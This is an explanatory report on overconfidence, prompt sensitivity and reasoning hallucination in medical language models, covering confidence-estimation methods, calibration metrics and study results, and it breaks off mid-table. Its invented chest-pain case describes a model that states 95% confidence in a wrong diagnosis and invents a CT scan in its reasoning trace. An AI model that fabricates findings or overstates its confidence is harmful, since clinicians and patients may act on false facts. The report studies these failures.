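# Overconfidence, prompt sensitivity and reasoning hallucinations in medical language models

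## What medical language models do and how they fail

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A medical language model is any such program used for medical questions, whether built for general use or trained further on medical text. Doctors use these models to look up treatments and summarise research, and patients use them to make sense of symptoms and test results. The models score well on medical examinations but also fail in ways that examination scores do not reveal. Researchers have documented three of these failures in detail. A model can attach high confidence to wrong answers (overconfidence). It can change its answer when a question is reworded without changing its medical content (prompt sensitivity). It can also write false reasoning steps before giving its answer (reasoning hallucination).

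### From prompt to answer

The prompt is all the text the model receives, including the instructions, case description and question. Software first cuts this text into tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. "Pain" is usually a single token, while "pericarditis" may take three or four. The model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable values. It takes in the sequence of tokens and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

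Those probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous amount of text and adjust its values to make the actual next token more probable. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) credits this method with giving models both their command of language and their broad knowledge of the world. Nothing in this stage marks a sentence as true or false. A phrase that often follows "chest pain" in medical writing gets a high probability, and may keep it even when the phrase does not fit the patient in the prompt.

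The program then has to choose a token, and it usually does so by sampling, which means drawing one at random according to the probabilities. Suppose the text so far ends with "The most likely diagnosis is", and treat each diagnosis as one token for simplicity. If the model gives heart attack 60%, then about six runs in ten of the same prompt will produce that diagnosis and the other four will produce something else. A setting called temperature controls how far the draw favours the front-runner. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

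| Next token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| heart attack | 78% | 60% | 47% |
| aortic dissection | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| pulmonary embolism | 2% | 10% | 19% |

As the temperature approaches zero, the program picks the most probable token every time, so the output becomes almost repeatable. Tiny numerical differences between computing runs can still change which token it picks when two are about equally probable. Repeatable output can also be wrong. If this patient has an aortic dissection, the program will keep giving the same wrong diagnosis at a temperature of zero.

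The model adds the chosen token to the end of the text, then repeats the whole computation to choose the next one. A 300-word answer takes roughly 400 rounds. In the standard design, the model cannot delete a token. It can write a correction later, but the earlier words stay in the text and still affect every token that follows.

Many current models write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before the final answer, containing findings, possible diagnoses, and arguments for and against each diagnosis. Users can ask for a trace in the prompt, and developers can train models to write one, either on worked examples that spell out each step or by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many attempts and training strengthens the patterns behind those that earn a reward. Ren and colleagues describe a range of rewards for medical models. Some score the diagnosis, the safety and the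 coherence of the reasoning together, while the simplest depend only on whether the final answer is correct. Under the simplest rewards, an attempt that reaches the right option through a false step receives the same reward as one whose steps are all sound. The trace consists of sampled tokens like any other output, and it is not guaranteed to record the computation that produced the answer.

A model's stated confidence, the number or words it gives when asked how sure it is, is also text that was likely to follow the preceding text. A reply of "95%" may not match the probability the model assigned to the diagnosis when writing it.

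### General-purpose models, medical models and clinical tools

Most people who ask a chatbot a medical question use a general-purpose product such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Other models have had extra medical training. One of the best known is MedGemma, a family of models that Google released for developers to download and adapt. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 61 models on a collection of 30 medical tests. Six of the models were specifically medical. Three of these were versions of MedGemma, with either 4 billion or 27 billion adjustable values, and the other three came from the Baichuan and AntAngelMed families.

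A few developers have trained medical language models from scratch on biomedical text, as Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities*. More often, they start with a general model and continue its pretraining on medical material. For EHR-R1, developers used 3.5 million patient records that follow people over time. Developers then fine-tune these models on questions paired with good answers. Doctors write or check the best of these answers, but their time is expensive, so many teams have a stronger general model generate the worked examples instead, which Ren and colleagues call the more prevalent strategy. Any false step the stronger model writes can end up in the weaker model's training data unless someone filters it out.

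Clinical tools add retrieval, in which software searches guidelines or papers and passes what it finds to the model before the model answers. The most prominent such tool is run by OpenEvidence, a US company founded in 2021. According to *OpenEvidence Assessment*, it answers a physician's plain-language question within seconds, drawing on licensed, peer-reviewed literature and citing it in the text. Retrieval lets a model use guidelines published after its training ended and gives the reader sources to check. But the model still writes the answer by next-token prediction, so it can misstate what a passage says. The search can also return the wrong passage.

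These categories overlap, since a clinical tool may run on a general-purpose model and a general chatbot may search the web. The distinction matters most when someone applies a test result, because a bare model's result may not hold for a product that adds retrieval, hidden instructions and filters.

### Who uses them

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which ran from 15 January to 2 February, gives the broadest recent figures on AI use by US physicians. Of the physicians who answered the question on use, 72% had brought at least one AI tool into their practice, up from 48% in 2024. The association's headline figure of 81% also counts the 9% who were uncertain which tools their practice offered. Both figures cover AI of every kind, including translation and billing software. Smaller shares used AI for tasks closer to this report's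 subject, with 39% using it to summarise research and standards of care (three times the share in 2024) and 17% using it to assist with diagnosis.

A study published in the medical journal JAMA on 15 October 2026 tracked use of OpenEvidence between January 2024 and June 2026. Monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265, and clinicians submitted about 270 million queries, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. About half the queries concerned clinical decisions, especially treatment, and 13.9% concerned diagnosis. The study covered 952,008 clinicians, of whom 556,200 were physicians and most of the others were nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Clinicians often asked about fields other than their own. According to Nonalgorithmic's essay *When the answer will be there* (2026), such questions made up 35% of the total in the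 specialty where they were rarest and 88% in emergency medicine, where they were most common. The essay also points out that three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence and that the data cannot show whether the answers were right. The out-of-field questions matter because a doctor working outside a familiar specialty is presumably less likely to spot a confident mistake.

Hospitals' use of medical language models may grow further. In December 2026, OpenEvidence began offering US hospitals free integration with their electronic record systems (Hughes 2026, *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*).

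Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) report in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* that 34% of US adults take health questions to a chatbot, based on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June. A quarter of all adults used chatbots to work out what was causing symptoms, 20% to understand lab results and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. A May survey by the health-policy organisation KFF (2026) found that 29% of adults used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024.

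In an earlier KFF poll (2026), conducted in February and March, 58% of those who had used AI for advice on their physical health in the past year later followed up with a doctor or other health care provider. The rest decided what to do next without consulting one. Doctors hear about only some of this use. In the American Medical Association's survey, 30% of physicians thought that most of their patients were probably using AI, but only 8% reported that most of their patients mentioned it.

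### One patient, three failures

In an invented case, a 58-year-old man arrives at an emergency department with severe chest pain that began suddenly an hour ago and spreads to his back. His blood pressure is 170/95 in the right arm and 130/80 in the left. His electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, is normal. Nobody has yet drawn blood or ordered a scan. The sudden onset, the spread to the back and the difference in blood pressure between his arms all point to an aortic dissection, a tear in the inner wall of the body's largest artery. He urgently needs a scan of the aorta.

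A doctor enters the case, and the model's answer is that the man is having a heart attack and needs blood thinners, which can make bleeding from a dissection much worse. Asked for its confidence, the model gives 95%. This looks like overconfidence, but one wrong answer cannot establish it, because about five of every hundred answers given with 95% confidence should be wrong. A model is overconfident when its confidence is higher than the share of its answers that are right, which can be measured only over many answers. Calibration is how closely the model's confidence matches that share.

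Suppose a doctor writes that a patient's pain "came on suddenly and goes through to his back", and the model correctly diagnoses an aortic dissection. A colleague changes only that wording, to "sudden-onset pain radiating to the back", and the model diagnoses a heart attack. This is prompt sensitivity, because the two descriptions mean the same thing to any clinician. If the colleague had left out the word "sudden", a different answer might have been reasonable, because how the pain began is evidence. Sampling alone can also change the answer between two runs of an identical prompt, so a tester has to measure how often that happens before blaming the wording.

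In a third run, the model correctly diagnoses the dissection, but its reasoning trace includes the sentence "The CT scan shows a tear in the aorta." No one has done a CT scan. This is a reasoning hallucination, a step that is false, contradicts the case or does not follow from the steps before it. The correct diagnosis makes the invented scan easier to miss. A hurried reader could assume the scan was already done and fail to order the one test the patient needs.

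These failures are different from a lack of knowledge. A model that had learned nothing about aortic dissection would get the case wrong, but it could still express uncertainty or abstain, meaning that it declines to answer or states that it needs more information. A model that is right 60% of the time and states 60% confidence has gaps in its knowledge but is not overconfident. In the rewording example, the model produced the correct diagnosis once, so it had learned the relevant association, but the second phrasing did not elicit it. The invented scan does not come from a missing medical fact, because the prompt contained enough information to show that no scan had taken place.

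Prompt sensitivity can come partly from gaps in medical knowledge. A model that knows little about a condition may give two diagnoses nearly equal probability, and then a trivial change of wording is enough to reverse their order. More medical training can help in such cases, but it does not guarantee that the model's stated confidence will match its accuracy or that its reasoning trace will keep to the facts of the case.

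### The examination-style tests

Most of the evidence on medical language models comes from a few public collections of questions with known answers. MedQA draws on medical licensing exams. Its English part has about 12,700 questions in the style of the US exam, most of which describe a patient in a paragraph and then ask for a diagnosis or a next step. A question based on the chest-pain case would describe the patient, ask "Which of the following is the most appropriate next step?" and list blood thinners, a CT scan of the aorta, an exercise test and an antacid as the options. MedMCQA has more than 190,000 four-option questions from Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medical training. Many of them are a single sentence that tests recall of one fact. In PubMedQA, the model receives a research question and the abstract of the paper that addressed it, with the conclusion removed, and has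 to answer yes, no or maybe.

These tests are appealing because a computer can mark thousands of answers in minutes. The usual score is accuracy, the share of questions where the model's choice matches the answer key (which contains some errors).

The score has limits even as a measure of knowledge. Models learn from huge collections of text, which may include the test questions and their answers. Spichak (2026) quotes Daniel Nadler, cofounder of OpenEvidence, complaining of an "obvious data contamination issue" in a study that compared general-purpose models with clinical tools. Nadler has a commercial interest, but the concern applies to any public test. Warner and colleagues add that leading models have largely mastered the questions that test recall, so those questions no longer distinguish between them. They also say that such tests bear little resemblance to work like drawing up a treatment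 plan from a patient's reports.

Medical educators have long distinguished what trainees know from what they do in practice. Peng and colleagues use George Miller's 1990 pyramid, which has four levels: "knows", "knows how", "shows how" and "does". Written examinations test the lower two. The top level is practice with real patients, where clinicians do not get an organized summary of the facts or a list of options that is sure to include the correct one. Ren and colleagues also object that examination questions often lack context a clinician would need.

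Accuracy barely detects any of the three failures, because it measures only whether the model chose the right option, not how it got there. The marking program that Warner and colleagues wrote strips out leftover reasoning text before it compares the answer with the key. This is sensible for marking, but the answer with the invented CT scan would have earned full credit. A standard run also can't show the effect of changes in wording, because it puts each question to the model in only one form. Even a second run with new wording can miss the problem if the tester compares only the totals. If 50 answers in 1,000 go from right to wrong and another 50 from wrong to right, the score stays the same, although the model has changed its answer on at least 100 questions.

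Accuracy scores do not take a model's confidence into account. Two models that each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly both score 90%, even if one reports 99% confidence in every answer and the other reports 99% in most answers but 50% in a small group that includes nearly all its mistakes. Only the second model's confidence helps a doctor tell which answers to check.

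## How a model's confidence is obtained and scored

To check whether a model's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones, testers need a confidence figure for each answer. They can ask the model for one, read the probability it assigned to the answer's tokens, or run the same prompt several times and count how often the answers agree. These methods can give different figures for the same answer. In the chest-pain case, a model's stated confidence in a heart attack might be 95%, while the probability of the answer's tokens is 60% and the model answers "heart attack" in seven out of ten runs.

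### Asking the model

A tester can ask a model for its confidence by adding one sentence to the prompt. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) told nine models to pick an option letter and rate their confidence from 0 to 100, using a fixed template for the reply. Other testers let the model answer first, then show it the question and its answer again and ask it to rate that answer. Both versions work in an ordinary chat window, so this is the method doctors and patients are most likely to use.

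The confidence scores that models state vary little. The models that Bentegeac and colleagues tested mostly gave multiples of five above 80, whether their answers were right or wrong. Such scores are of little use for separating right answers from wrong ones, whether or not they are too high.

A model's stated confidence also responds to things other than correctness. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) inserted ready-made answers into the replies of five open models and let each model write only the probability. The models gave plausible wrong answers almost as much confidence as correct ones, and their confidence in a correct answer changed when it was written in another accepted form. The questions covered general knowledge and school subjects, so the size of the effect in medicine is uncertain. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language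 Models* points out that models express certainty differently, so when two models are compared, part of the gap between them may come from that difference.

### Reading the probability of the answer

When a model answers with an option letter, the tester can look up the probability it gave that letter's token at the moment of writing it. Developer interfaces usually report the natural logarithm of the probability, so the tester converts it back, as *I-CALM* (2026) does:

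confidence = exp(log probability)

A log probability of −0.105 converts to a probability of 90%, and one of −0.69 converts to 50%. This method needs only one run and no extra questions to the model.

These numbers can be hard to get, because the tester must either run the model on their own computers or use a company interface that returns them. Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, compared 27 ways of estimating confidence and found that 16 require access to a model's internal numbers. Many closed models do not offer this access. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini in 2024 for this reason. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message that reasoning models do not support log probabilities. On Google's forum, the developer who wrote *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*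 got log probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash but not from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash. Anthropic's documentation for its OpenAI-compatible interface lists the log probability setting as ignored. Forum posts are weak evidence of company policy, but a hospital that buys access to a closed model should not count on being able to use this method.

Token probabilities, where available, are easiest to interpret for a one-letter answer. A diagnosis in words usually takes several tokens, so researchers have to choose how to combine their probabilities. Ren, Zhan and colleagues give the example of a wrong diagnosis, "Anticholinergic Toxicity", which the model wrote as five tokens. The model gave the first token, "Ant", a very low probability, but once it had written that, the rest of the name followed with high probability, and the average was 0.754. Suppose the first token had a probability of 20%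 and the other four 90% each. The ordinary average would be 76%. The geometric mean, which Kim and Kang use to avoid penalizing long answers, would be 67%. The product, which is the probability that the model would write exactly that name, would be 13%. All three can be called "token probability", so a reader who sees only the final figure cannot tell which one it is.

The score also depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang kept each answer fixed and changed only that text. The models gave their answers an average score of 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced them.

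A reasoning trace raises the probability of the final answer further. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), which studied models that handle images as well as text, found that this probability rises at nearly the same rate for right and wrong answers as the trace proceeds. By the end, the trace has often stated its conclusion several times, so the answer's tokens are easy to predict. A high probability at that point shows that the answer fits the trace, which may contain an error.

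### Sampling several answers

The last method needs no internal numbers from the model. The tester runs the same prompt K times, at a temperature above zero so that the answers can differ, and divides the count of the most common answer by K. If 14 of 20 runs give aortic dissection, the confidence is 70%.

This simple share ignores how the remaining answers are spread. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, illustrate the point with two sets of five answers, AAABB and AAABC. Option A has 60% in both, but the second set is more scattered. Entropy captures the difference:

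H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of runs that chose option i. Han and colleagues turn the entropy H into a score between 0 and 1 by computing 1 − H/log₂ k, where k is the number of options. With five options, five runs that answer AAABB score 0.58, and five that answer AAABC score 0.41.

Researchers need to group free-text answers by meaning before they compute the entropy, because "aortic dissection" and "a tear in the aorta" should count as the same answer. They often use a second language model for the grouping, and the resulting measure is called semantic entropy. Grouping mistakes cause errors in the confidence figure.

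A more serious problem is that a model can make the same mistake in every run. Flu, a cold and pneumonia are all possible when a patient reports little more than a fever. Ren, Zhan and colleagues describe a model that still answers flu nearly every time, which they attribute to its favouring common illnesses. Agreement between runs is close to 100%, although the case barely supports any diagnosis.

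Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested how often consistent answers are wrong on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its 50 runs on 77% of the entries, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. The questions were chosen to be hard, so the error rate would presumably be lower on a medical exam. Still, *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* reports overconfidence on medical problems by the same kind of measure, including from OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Ding also shuffled the answer options and found that some of the agreement came from their positions, which is a reason to shuffle them between runs.

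### Three scores for one set of answers

Once every answer has a confidence figure and a mark, right or wrong, the tester can score the confidence itself. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and uses only two levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 48 | 12 | 80% |
| 75% | 40 | 28 | 12 | 70% |
| All | 100 | 76 | 24 | 76% |

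Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The tester sorts the answers into groups, or bins, with similar confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and weights each bin's gap by the number of answers in it:

ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

In this formula nₖ is the number of answers in bin k and N is the total. The example has two occupied bins:

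ECE = 0.60 × |0.80 − 0.95| + 0.40 × |0.70 − 0.75| = 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.11

The model's confidence is off by 11 percentage points on average. The table shows that the model is overconfident at both levels, but ECE does not show the direction of the error because its formula discards the sign. ECE also depends on how the answers are binned, and with few answers a bin may hold only two or three. Han and colleagues give this as a weakness of their own ECE figures, which are based on 94 cases.

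The Brier score needs no bins. It takes the squared distance between each confidence figure pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and averages over all answers:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A right answer at 95% adds 0.0025 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.9025. At 75% the amounts are 0.0625 and 0.5625. The total is

48 × 0.0025 + 12 × 0.9025 + 28 × 0.0625 + 12 × 0.5625 = 19.45

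Dividing the total by 100 gives a Brier score of about 0.19, where zero is perfect. More than half of the total comes from the 12 wrong answers given with 95% confidence, because the score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The score also combines calibration, discrimination and accuracy into a single number, so a model can improve it just by getting more questions right.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination alone. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half:

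AUROC = (pairs with the right answer higher + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

The example has 76 right and 24 wrong answers, which makes 1,824 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 48 × 12 = 576 pairs. Another 912 pairs are ties, because both answers are at 95% or both at 75%, and each tie counts as half. The AUROC is therefore (576 + 456)/1,824, or about 0.57, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Stated confidence tends to produce many ties because models reuse a few round numbers, and this lowers its AUROC.

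None of these scores is enough on its own. A model that gave 76% confidence to every answer in the example would have an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.18, both better than the original model's. But its AUROC would be 0.5, so its confidence would not help anyone decide which answers to check.

### Declining the doubtful questions

The practical reason for wanting a confidence figure is to decide when to rely on a model's answer. A hospital could set a confidence cut-off, let the model answer questions above it, and send the rest to a doctor. The share of questions the model answers is called its coverage.

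In the example, the only useful cut-off lies between 75% and 95%. The model then answers 60 questions and gets 12 wrong, so coverage falls from 100% to 60% while the error rate falls only from 24% to 20%. Doctors answer the other 40 questions, including 28 that the model had right. With perfect discrimination, the model could have answered 76 questions without an error.

Better calibration would not help pick out the wrong answers here. If the developer relabelled 95% as 80% and 75% as 70%, the ECE would drop to zero, but the same 60 answers would be above the cut-off and the same 12 of them would be wrong. Relabelling would still be worth doing, because it would give doctors an accurate figure.

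The results of Bentegeac and colleagues show that a confidence measure with stronger discrimination can retain more answers with fewer errors among them. GPT-4o answered 11% of their questions incorrectly. Their figures imply that the best cut-off for stated confidence gives coverage of about 62% and an error rate of 5%, while the best cut-off for token probability gives coverage of about 72% and an error rate of 2%. They chose and tested each cut-off on the same questions, so a hospital should expect somewhat worse results on new ones.

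### Which method separates right from wrong

There is strong evidence for using token probability on exam questions with a one-letter answer. Bentegeac and colleagues ran their main test in May and June 2024 on 2,522 US licensing questions from MedQA, and token probability had a higher AUROC than stated confidence in all nine models. The AUROC for stated confidence ranged from 0.51 for Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, to 0.70 for GPT-4o, and the AUROC for token probability ranged from 0.71 to 0.87 for the same two models. GPT-4o's Brier scores were nearly the same for both methods (0.10 for stated confidence and 0.09 for token probability), because a model that is usually right and always states high confidence gets only a small penalty on most answers. Token probability did worse where small models struggled with the questions. On the exam from mainland China, its AUROC for Phi-3-Mini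 was only 0.56.

Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, reached a different ranking. They tested ten open models on 1,810 questions from 11 specialties and found that semantic entropy over ten samples did best overall, while scores based on token probabilities did poorly. The two results probably conflict less than they seem to, because the studies scored different parts of the output. Bentegeac and colleagues used the probability of one letter in a fixed position, whereas Testoni and Calixto had the models write longer answers and scored the probability of the whole text, much of which is phrasing with no bearing on the diagnosis. When Bentegeac and colleagues scored the full reply, they saw a milder version of the same effect, with the AUROC for Llama 3.1-70b falling from 0.84 to 0.77.

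Sampling also did best in an earlier comparison, which Testoni and Calixto set out to extend. The earlier study tested all three methods with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3 on open-ended questions, with 15 samples per question and physicians marking the answers. For diagnosis, the best agreement measure reached an AUROC between 0.68 and 0.79 depending on the model, though asking the model for its confidence worked better for Llama 3. Nearly every measure worked less well for choosing a treatment, where several options may be partly right. The agreement measure with the best discrimination compared the answers as numerical vectors. Its values bunched between 0.8 and 1.0, so they could be used to rank answers but not read as percentages. Having GPT-4 count the matching answers gave slightly weaker discrimination but much better calibration.

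Some of the disagreement in this literature may come from how researchers measure confidence. In Kim and Kang's experiment, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.70. Token probability scored 0.57 when they read it after the bare question and 0.76 when they read it after the prompt that had produced the answer. The answers were identical in both cases, so either method could have appeared better depending on which prompt they used to read token probability.

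The type of medical question also matters. Ren, Zhan and colleagues turned three medical datasets into open-ended diagnosis tasks and compared 27 existing methods, none of which was best on all three. Of these, stated confidence discriminated best on two datasets of doctor–patient dialogues but poorly on cases from MedQA, where agreement between samples did best. The entropy of the token probabilities, tested with Llama 3.1, had an AUROC of 0.77 on MedQA but 0.50, no better than guessing, on DDXPlus, a set of synthetic patients. Each dataset contributed only 171 to 231 cases, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a drop that large. The researchers' new method, MedConf, beat the existing ones on all three datasets. It retrieves the typical symptoms of the suspected disease, has the model check which of them the patient's information supports, contradicts or leaves out, and calculates confidence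 from the result.

Testoni and Calixto found similar variation between specialties. With semantic entropy, GPT-4.1 had an AUROC of about 0.90 in cardiology and 0.75 in gastroenterology, although its accuracy was about 90% in both. Each specialty had 145 questions, so GPT-4.1 gave only about 15 wrong answers in each, and part of this gap may be noise. Llama 3.2-3B, the smallest model tested, had the best AUROC in obstetrics and gynaecology, although it answered only 51% of those questions correctly. Its calibration across all specialties was among the worst.

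Ten samples per question cost roughly ten times as much as one, so Testoni and Calixto also tried to get a confidence figure from a single reasoning trace. They counted the tokens in the trace, the questions the model posed to itself, and the occurrences of the word "Wait". They then fitted a simple regression to 40% of the questions, using the marks as the target, and tested it on the rest. These are the AUROCs for the six more common specialties:

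| Measure | DeepSeek-R1-70B | s1.1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Features of the trace | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The trace features clearly beat the token scores for DeepSeek-R1-70B but were no better than the better token score for s1.1-32B. They had the lowest ECE of any measure for both models, at 0.01 and 0.04. That comparison favors them because only the regression was trained on answers marked right or wrong. A feature's link to correctness can also differ between models. More uses of "Wait" were associated with wrong answers in DeepSeek-R1-70B but with right answers in s1.1-32B, while longer traces were associated with wrong answers in both.

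Han and colleagues tested newer models, released up to November 2025, and combined two of the methods. They gave four models 94 multiple-choice cases with ultrasound images and ran each case 20 times. Their combined measure, the Top Weighted Score, multiplies the share of runs that chose an option by the average confidence the model stated for it, and takes the highest result. If 12 of 20 runs choose A with an average confidence of 80% and 8 choose B with 90%, A scores 48, B scores 36, and the model's confidence in A is 48%. The AUROCs were:

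| Model | Stated confidence, first run | Agreement over 20 runs | Top Weighted Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

The combined score did better than agreement alone in every model, but 94 cases are too few to establish margins of that size. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the first stated confidence did better than both. The clearer gain was in calibration. GPT-5's ECE was 0.18 for its first stated confidence, 0.21 for agreement and 0.10 for the combined score. Some of that gain comes from arithmetic, because multiplying two figures below 100% always gives a lower one, which is bound to help a model whose confidence is too high. Han and colleagues devised the score after collecting the data, and they call for a test on independent cases.

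They also timed the runs. One GPT-5 run took 71 seconds on average, and 20 runs took 29 minutes. About ten runs were enough for stable scores, but those took 16 minutes, partly because a few calls stalled. Sending the runs in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the bill. The man with chest pain may have a tearing aorta, so 16 minutes is too long to wait to find out whether to trust the first answer.

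## Overconfidence on questions that have a right answer

Overconfidence is easiest to measure on exam questions, because they have an answer key. Most of the large tests measure it using the model's stated confidence.

### High confidence on right and wrong answers

Naderi, Safavi-Naini and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Reported Confidence of Large Language Models in Gastroenterology*, compared 48 models, more than any other study. Between March and December 2024, they gave each model 300 multiple-choice questions and asked it to rate its confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. The questions came from a 2022 self-assessment exam of the American College of Gastroenterology. The exam is behind a paywall, so the models are less likely to have been trained on it. Doctors who took it answered about 75% of the questions correctly on average.

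The models' accuracy ranged from 30% for a compressed version of Llama 3 8B to 82% for OpenAI's o1-preview. Their average confidence ranged from 8.0 to 9.6 out of 10, and every model's confidence was higher than its accuracy. Confidence stayed flat as the questions got harder, while accuracy fell. Confidence also poorly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The best AUROC was 0.63 (for o1-mini), where 0.5 is chance. Only five models had a Brier score better than 0.25, which a model would get by stating 50% confidence every time.

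The stronger models were better calibrated, but mostly because they got more questions right. o1-preview had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), at 0.10, and the gap between its average confidence (9.15 out of 10) and its accuracy (82%) accounts for nearly all of that error. Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models, had an average confidence of 8.13, an accuracy of 31% and an ECE of 0.51. The two models differed by 51 percentage points in accuracy but only 10 in confidence. o1-preview's confidence scores separated its right answers from its wrong ones no better than those of older models did, with an AUROC of 0.58, against 0.61 for GPT-4.

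Some features of the test may have made the models look worse. The models saw only text, although 138 of the questions came with images. That probably lowered their accuracy, though a well-calibrated model would have lowered its confidence too. Naderi and colleagues also picked the prompt that gave the highest accuracy. It told the model to act as an expert, which they acknowledge may have encouraged overconfidence.

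*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models on 655 questions from 2023 licensing exams in five specialties, plus two GPT-4 rewordings of each, for a total of 1,965. The models gave their confidence by dividing 100% between the four answer options. Averaged over the models, confidence was 76.1% in right answers and 74.4% in wrong ones. Less accurate models tended to be more confident, and Qwen2-7B was slightly more confident when it was wrong than when it was right.

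The largest gap in confidence between right and wrong answers in their results table is 5.9 points, for Llama 3 70B, though their abstract gives it as 5.4 points, for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's confidence scores varied by about 15 points around their average, so with a gap of 5.4 points, the scores for right and wrong answers overlap almost entirely. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the AUROC would be about 0.60, the same value Naderi and colleagues measured for GPT-4o.

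The two studies agree much less on whether the models are overconfident. Omar and colleagues found seven of their 12 models overconfident on average, but the three most accurate ones, along with Llama 3 70B, had average confidence below their accuracy. Several models took part in both tests:

| Model | Naderi and colleagues: accuracy | Confidence | Omar and colleagues: accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
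| GPT-4o | 74% | 89% | 74% | 63% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74% | 86% | 74% | 70% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70% | 85% | 72% | 69% |
| GPT-4 | 67% | 90% | 66% | 84% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 54% | 88% | 51% | 84% |

GPT-4o answered 74% of the questions correctly in both tests, yet its confidence was 26 points lower in the second. The tests used different questions, so the cause is uncertain, but the format probably explains much of the gap. A model that divides 100% between four options has to give each alternative a number, which it doesn't have to do when it only rates its own answer. The format made much less difference to GPT-4 and Mixtral, whose confidence stayed above 80% in both tests. A measurement of a model's overconfidence therefore applies only to the format used. In both formats, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones poorly.

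### Newer models and differences between specialties

In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, published in June 2026, Boie and colleagues tested six models from a later generation. They drew 100 questions from each of 20 specialties in MedMCQA, the collection of Indian entrance exam questions. Each model answered all 2,000 questions and rated its confidence in each answer from 0 to 100 in a second prompt.

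| Model | Right | Wrong | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 11.4% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 8.9% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 11.4% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 9.6% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 14.3% | 0.127 |

Accuracy does not explain all of these differences. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini got the same share of questions right, but GPT-5-mini's ECE was 50% higher. Gemini 2.5 came second in accuracy but fifth in calibration. Boie and colleagues did not report AUROC in their main results, so the table does not show whether the newer models' confidence scores are better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

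Calibration varied even more between specialties. Averaged over the six models, ECE was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. Some of the lower figure is probably noise, because ECE counts deviations in either direction as error. With 100 questions and a true accuracy of 90%, chance typically moves the measured accuracy by about three points, so even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of a few hundredths. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the 0.141, though, and the models were consistently overconfident in social and preventive medicine.

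The models also had their lowest accuracy in social and preventive medicine and their highest on skin questions. Boie and colleagues suggest that some specialties have more debatable answer keys, and an error in the key makes a model look overconfident when it was right. They did not control for question difficulty or style, so the results don't establish a particular weakness in preventive medicine. The results still give a hospital reason to check calibration in the specialties where it plans to use a model, because an average over 20 specialties can hide a gap of this size.

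### What an ECE of 0.10 means

Boie and colleagues interpret an ECE of 0.10 as a rate of confidently wrong recommendations of "at least one in ten decisions". This does not follow from the definition. Each of the invented models below gives 1,000 answers, all with the same confidence, and each has an ECE of exactly 0.10:

| Confidence in every answer | Right | Wrong | Wrong with at least 90% confidence |
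|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 900 | 100 | 100 |
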